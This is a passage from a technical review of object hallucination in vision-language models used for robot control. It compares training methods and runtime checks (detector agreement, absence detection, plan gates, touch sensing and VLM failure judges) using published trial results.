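A model might invent fewer objects if it learned where objects are. In *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024) tested this by training otherwise identical VLMs with and without two location tasks. In one, the model had to draw a box around a described object or describe the contents of a box. In the other, it had to write captions that included each object's coordinates.

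These tasks had little or no effect on hallucination in ordinary captions. On photographs from a collection not used in training, the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image rose from 12.4% to 12.6% for a model built on Vicuna and fell from 14.5% to 12.5% for one built on Llama 3. Requiring coordinates in the caption itself reduced hallucination on these photographs by at most 2.4 points, and coverage of real objects fell by 2 to 4 points. The researchers used less training data than many developers do, and they don't rule out a benefit at a larger scale.

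In one example, a model invented a woman in a painting and drew a box around her, much as ER 1.5 pointed to a wheelbarrow that was not there.

### Checking the finished text

Woodpecker, a 2023 system, corrects a caption after the VLM has written it. A language model picks out the objects in the caption and writes questions about them. An object detector looks for each object, a question-answering model checks details such as colour, and the language model rewrites the caption to fit the results. Chakraborty and colleagues similarly gave planners feedback that named the objects missing from the scene. In *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, Sanogo and Ardiccioni (2025) identify Woodpecker's need for several specialised models as a drawback.

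Detectors also make mistakes, and their scores depend on how the software words the query. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, therefore check whether a detector finds an object in the same place when asked in different ways. For a caption that mentions a handbag, the method works as follows:

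1. The software sends the detector four queries, such as "handbag" and "a photo of handbag". For each query, the detector returns boxes with match scores.
2. The software averages the four best match scores to get $m$.
3. It compares the four best boxes. $\rho$ is the share that belong to the largest overlapping group, and $u$ is the average overlap within that group. $d$ measures how clearly the best boxes beat the runners-up, with 0.5 for a tie.
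4. It combines these figures into $S = \sqrt{m \times \rho u d}$ and deletes the handbag from the caption if $S$ is below a fixed threshold.

Suppose $m$ is 0.4 for a real handbag, all four boxes overlap by 90%, and $d$ is 0.8. Then $S$ is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.72}$, or 0.54. Now suppose an invented handbag gets the same match scores from the detector, so those scores alone cannot separate it from the real one. If only two boxes overlap, by 60%, and $d$ is 0.6, then $S$ is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.18}$, or 0.27.

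On 500 photographs, the check reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B captions that mentioned an invented object from 49.4% to 32.8%. Deleting the same number of objects at random reduced it to 43.4%, so more than a third of the improvement could come from naming fewer objects. The check deleted 464 objects, but the captions contained only 373 that were clearly invented and 38 that were ambiguous. At least 53 of the deleted objects were therefore real, and the true number is higher because about a third of the captions still contained an invented object.

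The check added 0.37 seconds to the 2.36 seconds that LLaVA took per picture. It is weakest on small, hidden or repeated objects. If a counter holds several identical glasses, the four queries may lead to different glasses, and the disagreement lowers the score of an object that is present.

Looking at the picture again might restore objects that the model left out of a caption, which a check that only deletes objects can't do. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B's first answer was uncertain, Sanogo and Ardiccioni had it re-examine enlarged parts of the picture that had received little attention. In their example, the model's count of cars in a car park rose from 12 to 21. The method reduced the hallucination rate by 9.8 points, but each round requires several more runs of the model, and the model checks its own answer.

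### How saying less improves the score

Changing the strength of the attention method shows how misleading a fabrication score can be. The table gives Song and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Strength | Captions with an invented object | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 47.9% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| 0.5 | 24.2% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| 0.6 | 2.6% | 37.8% | 54.6% |
| 0.7 | 1.4% | 8.9% | 16.2% |

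A strength of 0.7 reduces invented objects the most, but the captions then mention only about one in eleven of the real objects. Song and colleagues recognise this problem and use 0.5. At that setting, F1 is still no better than with the method off, because the loss in recall offsets the gain in precision.

Whether a robot benefits from such a trade depends on what it uses the description for. Lee's averages imply that in 100 photographs, the original LLaVA names about 236 real objects and 84 invented ones, counting each kind of object once per picture. RLAIF-V names about 204 real objects and 16 invented ones. It invents 68 fewer objects and misses 32 more, so the trade is worthwhile only if missing an object is less than about twice as harmful as inventing one.

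That may be true for a robot choosing something to pick up, since an invented target often leads only to an empty grasp. It is probably not true for a robot that checks for a hand or a power strip before it pours. That robot might do better to use the original model's longer list, or Lee's combination of the two, and take a second look at each reported hazard. VCD's shift towards "yes" could also help the robot detect hazards, but lowering the threshold for "yes" would have a similar effect without a second run of the model.

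Answering "no" more often, like shortening captions, makes a model miss more of the objects that are present. When Ren and colleagues gave their detector evidence more weight in yes-or-no questions, LLaVA's recall fell from 84.9% at a weight of 2 to 72.1% at a weight of 5. Accuracy had already peaked at 2, so most of the extra caution did not help.

### A trial on a walking robot

Of the methods above, only the attention method has results from a robot. The trials of VCD, preference training and the text checks used images, although *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) cites 3D-VCD, a version of VCD for embodied agents. The feature unlearning tested earlier on a Franka arm also changes the model itself, but it targets a VLA's movements.

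Song and colleagues tested the attention method on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. LLaVA-1.5-7B described the camera image and named an object to walk to. A detector then located the object, and other software planned a path using depth and laser measurements. With the method, the average number of named targets that could not be found in the scene fell from 0.92 to 0.25 per run. The robot's success rate rose from 66.7% to 91.7% with one target and from 41.7% to 75.0% when it had to visit two.

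Each condition had 12 tasks with ten runs each. All four success rates are exact twelfths (8, 11, 5 and 9 out of 12), which would be unlikely if the 120 runs in each condition were independent. The repeated runs of a task probably nearly always ended the same way, or the researchers counted each task once. Either way, the evidence is closer to 12 trials per condition than to 120.

The trial still shows that reducing hallucinated targets can reduce failed journeys. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the robot avoided obstacles with its laser scanner rather than relying on LLaVA. The researchers counted hallucinated targets but not omitted objects, even though the same setting had reduced recall by ten points in the caption tests.

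## Trials of checks between the model and the robot's motion

Even a model that hallucinates less will sometimes report an object that isn't there, so a robot also needs ways to catch the error before it does harm. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the red mug in the sink, but there is no mug. The robot could discover this before it plans, before its arm moves, while its gripper closes or after the attempt. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) similarly distinguishes between making a plan, checking it before execution and updating it during execution.

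### Before planning

In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained an existing VLA, LLARVA, to question its instructions, using a method called Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA). The training data mixed valid instructions with ones that named absent objects. If the instruction is to close the blue safe but the scene has only a jar, IVA should reply that it sees no safe and ask whether the user meant the jar. If the instruction is to open an elephant, it should reply that there is no elephant and stop.

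The researchers tested IVA in 225 simulated episodes, 25 for each of nine tasks. It detected every instruction that named a plausible but absent object. For absurd objects, the paper's text reports a detection rate of 97.8%, but its per-task results average 95.6%. IVA completed 42.7% of the valid tasks and LLARVA 38.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. LLARVA detected no false premises, but its developers had trained it only to produce motions for valid instructions, so it had no way to refuse.

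Hsieh and colleagues don't report how often IVA refused a valid instruction, but its success rates limit the possible refusal rate for some tasks. It slid a block correctly in 92% of episodes, so it refused at most 8% of those instructions. It never managed to close a jar, so it could have refused that instruction often.

The test also changed the instructions but left the usual objects in the scene. IVA could have learned, without looking for a safe, that the word "safe" doesn't belong in the jar task. The GR00T model that Jang and colleagues trained learned to recognise odd text in much the same way. A harder test would be to remove the jar and then ask for it.

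A separate detector doesn't depend on the planner's expectations. In *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory*, Paul, Butani and Martinson (2026) tested software that searches pictures a robot has already taken. They used recordings of eight apartments, with 100 requests for each, 30% of them for absent objects. The software first picked the five pictures whose captions best matched the request. Then either a language model read the captions or SAM 3, a general model for outlining objects, examined the pictures.

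| Method | Absent objects rejected | Present objects found |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading captions | 8.5% | 76.8% |
| SAM 3 on five pictures | 92.5% | 63.8% |
| Language model with captions and SAM 3's scores | 77.5% | 78.3% |
| SAM 3 on every picture | 67.6% | 72.5% |

The language model did poorly partly because its prompt allowed it to infer objects missing from the captions, which can't list everything. For example, it could infer that a kitchen with a sink and a bottle of cleaner probably had dish soap too. Searching every picture was less reliable than searching five, because each extra picture gave SAM 3 another chance to mistake a lookalike for the object. It also took about five minutes for 1,000 pictures, compared with under two seconds for five.

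In a home, the low rate of finding present objects matters more than the 92.5% rate of rejecting absent ones, because most requests are for things that exist. If the mug is there in 95 of 100 requests, SAM 3 on five pictures would miss it about 34 times and correctly report its absence about five times. Most of its "not found" reports would be false, so the robot should respond by looking again or asking. SAM 3 also did about 17 points worse on descriptive requests such as "blue cup" than on single nouns. In a smaller test with pictures from a real robot, the same method wrongly reported finding one of 15 absent objects and found 18 of 21 present ones.

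The robot can also gather new evidence before it plans. In the soup experiment by Tanaka and colleagues, a separate search phase made the robot halt much more often when the carrot was missing. It also helped the robot find salt and pepper in the cabinet when the instruction asked for chicken soup without mentioning them. GPT-5.5 completed the seasoned recipe in 3 of 20 runs without the search phase and in 19 of 20 with it. Gemini 3.5 Flash completed it in only 7 of 20 runs with the search phase. It often opened the left side of the cabinet and found the salt, then sometimes treated the whole cabinet as searched, although the pepper was on the right.

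Repeating a question takes less effort than searching but adds less evidence. The system in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) asks a VLM the same yes-or-no question in five wordings and takes the majority answer. This can correct for an unlucky phrasing, but not for a misreading of the picture that all five answers share. The system can also move to a better viewpoint if the VLM judges the current one inadequate, which provides new evidence. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) describes a method in which object detectors check whether an object exists and a VLM judges finer details such as its attributes.

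### Before the arm moves

If the planner writes a plan for the mug anyway, software can still block it. In *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision*, Adami, Tubaldo and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM to write behaviour trees, which are programs made of actions and conditions. Software runs through the tree many times a second, and each part returns success, failure or "still running". Told to put a black object on a white one in a scene with neither, the model wrote a well-formed tree using two invented names, "black_cylinder_0" and "white_cube_1", in the same format as the names of real objects.

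Adami and colleagues state that the robot halts without moving because the perception module can't locate the invented cylinder and the first condition fails. They don't give a number for physical trials, and their explanation is incomplete. The condition they cite tests whether the gripper has reached the object. It also fails at the start of every ordinary move, and in their trees it runs alongside the move, so the arm would stay still only if the move command had no coordinates. That is likely for an invented name, but software that substituted a default or remembered position would send the arm there.

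A plan that uses real names can pass this check and still be wrong. When told to swap two cylinders, the same model planned to put one where the other was still standing. When the researchers described a suction gripper, the model planned to switch on the suction before the arm had left its starting position.

Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, built stricter checks into a real robot arm that pours water, coffee beans and other materials. Their system works as follows:

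1. A detector finds objects in the camera image, and a depth camera measures how far away they are. Software gives each object a name and adds it to a 3D model of the scene as a simple cylinder.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 reads the instruction and the list of objects, without the picture, and chooses a source and a target. If two cups fit the description, it asks the user.
3. Software rejects a command that has the wrong format, sets a tilt angle outside the allowed range or names an object that isn't in the 3D model.
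4. A motion planner fills in a fixed template for the action, tests the whole path for reach and collisions, and only then sends it to the arm.

The system completed 72.5% of 40 trials across four pouring tasks. A hand-written script completed 50.0%, and the same language model without the fixed order of steps completed 47.5%. These differences don't show how much the checks helped, because the researchers didn't test the system without them. They also didn't ask the system for an object that was absent. The design should reject an invented mug in step 3, unless the detector has put one in the model.

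Such a check works only if the 3D model is complete and current and its names match those in the plan. A faulty detector can defeat the check in three ways. If it labels a bowl as a mug, the name passes the check and the planner finds a safe path to the bowl. If it misses a real mug, the software rejects a valid request. If it misses a glass beside the mug, the collision test treats the glass as free space. Depth data doesn't correct these errors, because the software takes the median distance inside the detector's box, whatever surface is there.

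The same system moved fruit into a bowl in nine of ten attempts. In the tenth, its position estimate for an object near the edge of the camera's view was wrong, and the arm hit something as it approached. The path had passed the collision test, which used the wrong estimate.

A VLA's output contains no names to look up, so *STAGE* (Jin, Liang and Shen, 2026) puts a gate called VISA between the VLA and the robot's motion. A separate VLM reads the picture and instruction and fills in a form that includes the target, whether it exists and which actions are allowed. Software then passes or withholds the VLA's action. Without the gate, OpenVLA's next action for an invalid instruction was almost the same as for the original valid one in 92.7% of cases. The gate cut this to 2.8% and let 94.0% of valid instructions through.

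Those invalid instructions followed templates. VISA withheld only 78.0% of 300 others that were worded more freely. When the VLM was asked a plain yes-or-no question instead, 87.0% were withheld and 98.2% of valid instructions passed, although this method had done much worse than the form on prohibitions such as "do not pick up the bowl". "Invalid" also covers blank, ambiguous and impossible instructions, so none of these rates is specific to absent objects. Jin and colleagues note that the gate doesn't check for collisions or whether a grasp is possible.

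A second VLM can also review a written plan. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), the reviewer receives the plan, a list of permitted objects and the picture that the planner used, and must reject any step that contradicts the picture. It can detect a mug that the planner included because of a learned association when the picture shows none. However, because both models use the same picture, both may mistake a reflection in it for a mug.

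### While the gripper closes

If the false mug passes all of these checks and the arm reaches for it, a touch sensor can still provide evidence that doesn't come from a picture. OpenVLA carried its empty gripper towards the destination in 38% of the simulated runs described earlier. A simple rule that stopped the arm when the gripper held nothing could have cut most of those movements short.

Contact is only weak evidence that a grasp will hold. In *TacPrint* (2026), a robot that closed its gripper as soon as it registered contact succeeded in 15 of 40 trials. When it first used a detailed map of the contact to adjust its position, it succeeded in 35. Contact also doesn't identify the object, since a bowl presses on the sensor much as a mug does. More detailed readings might help. According to *VLA-Touch* (2025), GPT-4o could only guess at an object's hardness from a picture, but judged it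 correctly 75% of the time when given the touch readings in words.

An empty gripper doesn't prove that the object is absent either. *Blind Dexterous Grasping via Real2Sim2Real Tactile Policy Learning* (2026) reports 100 attempts by a robot hand that worked by touch alone. In 15 of the 73 failures, the hand closed on nothing although the object was there, and in 35 the object slipped during the lift. A robot should therefore keep checking while it lifts, and feel around or look again before it reports that the mug is missing. *DA-GRD* (2026) describes a method that uses touch to recover when the object has shifted since the camera located it.

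Touch can reveal a bad grasp before the failure is visible, which saves time. In *When Does Touch Matter?* (2026), a robot using vision alone grasped its target in 14 of 25 trials in cluttered scenes, and often had no sign of a bad grasp until it lifted its hand without the object. In one scene where the vision-only robot had failed, the version with touch rejected the poor contact, gripped again and completed the lift. But a touch sensor can detect an error only after the arm has arrived. If a hot pan or someone's hand is where the mug should be, the contact that reveals the error may also cause an injury.

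### After the attempt

Finally, a VLM can watch a recording and judge whether the mug ended up in the sink. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan and colleagues compared 13 VLM-based detectors on this task. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, achieved the balanced accuracy of 0.77 reported earlier, compared with 0.50 for guessing. About three quarters of the failures had happened naturally, whereas many earlier tests relied on staged ones.

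Accuracy depended mostly on what the camera could show. The detectors did best when the outcome was clear from which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success may depend on whether a small part is fully inserted, none scored above 0.60. The researchers looked through some of the errors, without counting them systematically, and found that the models usually caught a robot handling the wrong object but usually missed a gripper closing on nothing. If the pattern holds, a VLM judge would often notice that the robot had put a bowl in the sink, which a touch sensor can't detect, but would often miss an empty grasp, which a touch sensor detects easily.

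The errors also tended to be failures labelled as successes. In one recording, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl was empty in every later frame. Gemma-4-31B, the best open model, wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl and labelled the attempt a success. In another, grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera, but two other cameras showed them on the table. The model again labelled the attempt a success. Of 30 staged kitchen episodes that all ended in failure, Gemini 3 Flash labelled 12 as failures in the main test and 17 in a later run.

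More computation helped only a little. Gemma's reasoning was longer for its wrong answers than for its right ones. A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, and cost about three times as much. Cropping the video to the part that showed the outcome raised Gemini's score from 0.773 to 0.797. The cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 right ones wrong.

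A detector that raises many false alarms can still score well if most of the attempts in the test are failures. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to find robot failures, caught all 30 failures in one set of recordings but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Its published accuracy of about 81% came from a test in which 80% of the attempts had failed, so answering "failure" every time would have scored 80%.

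If the judge wrongly reports a failure, the robot usually tries again, but a wrong report of success cancels the retry and starts the next step as if the last one had worked. The robot may then turn on the tap to wash a mug that was never in the sink. Wrong reports of success can also affect future robots, because developers use such verdicts to select training data and to reward policies. Suppose a new policy succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts and the judge is right 77% of the time about both successes and failures. The judge would approve 77 real successes and 207 failures, so nearly three quarters of the approved examples would teach the wrong behaviour, possibly including the empty-handed journeys that the training was meant to eliminate.

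### How the checks compare

| Check | Effect on a request for an absent mug | False alarms | When it acts | What it shares with the model it checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVA | Caught every plausible absent object in simulation | No separate figure | Before motion | Everything |
| SAM 3 on five stored pictures | Rejects about 92% | Misses about 36% of present objects | Within 2 seconds, before planning | Camera |
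| Name lookup and collision test | Rejects the plan unless the detector has listed a mug | Rejects any object the detector misses | Before motion | The list of objects |
| VISA | Withheld 78% to 97% of invalid instructions of all kinds | Withholds about 6% of valid instructions | Before motion, after an extra VLM run | Picture and instruction |
| Touch | Detects an empty grip but accepts a wrong object | A poor grip on a real object can look like absence | After the arm arrives | Nothing, if separate software reads the sensor |
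| VLM judge | Often notices a wrong object and misses an empty grip | Varies widely between models | After the attempt | Often the camera, sometimes the model |

These rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the checks, but they do suggest which ones to combine. A second VLM that looks at the same images may help less than expected. Navasardyan and colleagues found that two detectors shared, on average, only 28% of the errors that either one made, yet a vote among the best three was barely more accurate than the best one alone. A name lookup and a touch sensor should complement each other better, because if the detector lists a mug that isn't there, the gripper will still close on nothing, unless another object is in its place.

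Every added check can also stop a valid task. If a robot required approval from both SAM 3 and VISA, and their errors were independent, only about 60% of valid requests would reach the arm (0.638 × 0.94). The robot would do better to look again after a "not found", then ask a person if its uncertainty remains above a threshold calibrated on past cases. An unresolved name or a predicted collision should still stop the robot, because it has no safe motion to carry out until it resolves the problem.

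Most of these checks concern objects named in the instruction or plan. If the detector overlooks a wine glass, the glass appears in neither the plan nor the 3D model, so the lookup and the collision test both pass. A touch sensor in the gripper may also register nothing when the robot's elbow knocks the glass over. A map that treats every solid surface as an obstacle, whether or not a detector can name it, would cover more of these cases. The walking robot's laser scanner worked roughly this way, though it could still miss transparent objects, as in the Serve delivery robot's crash.
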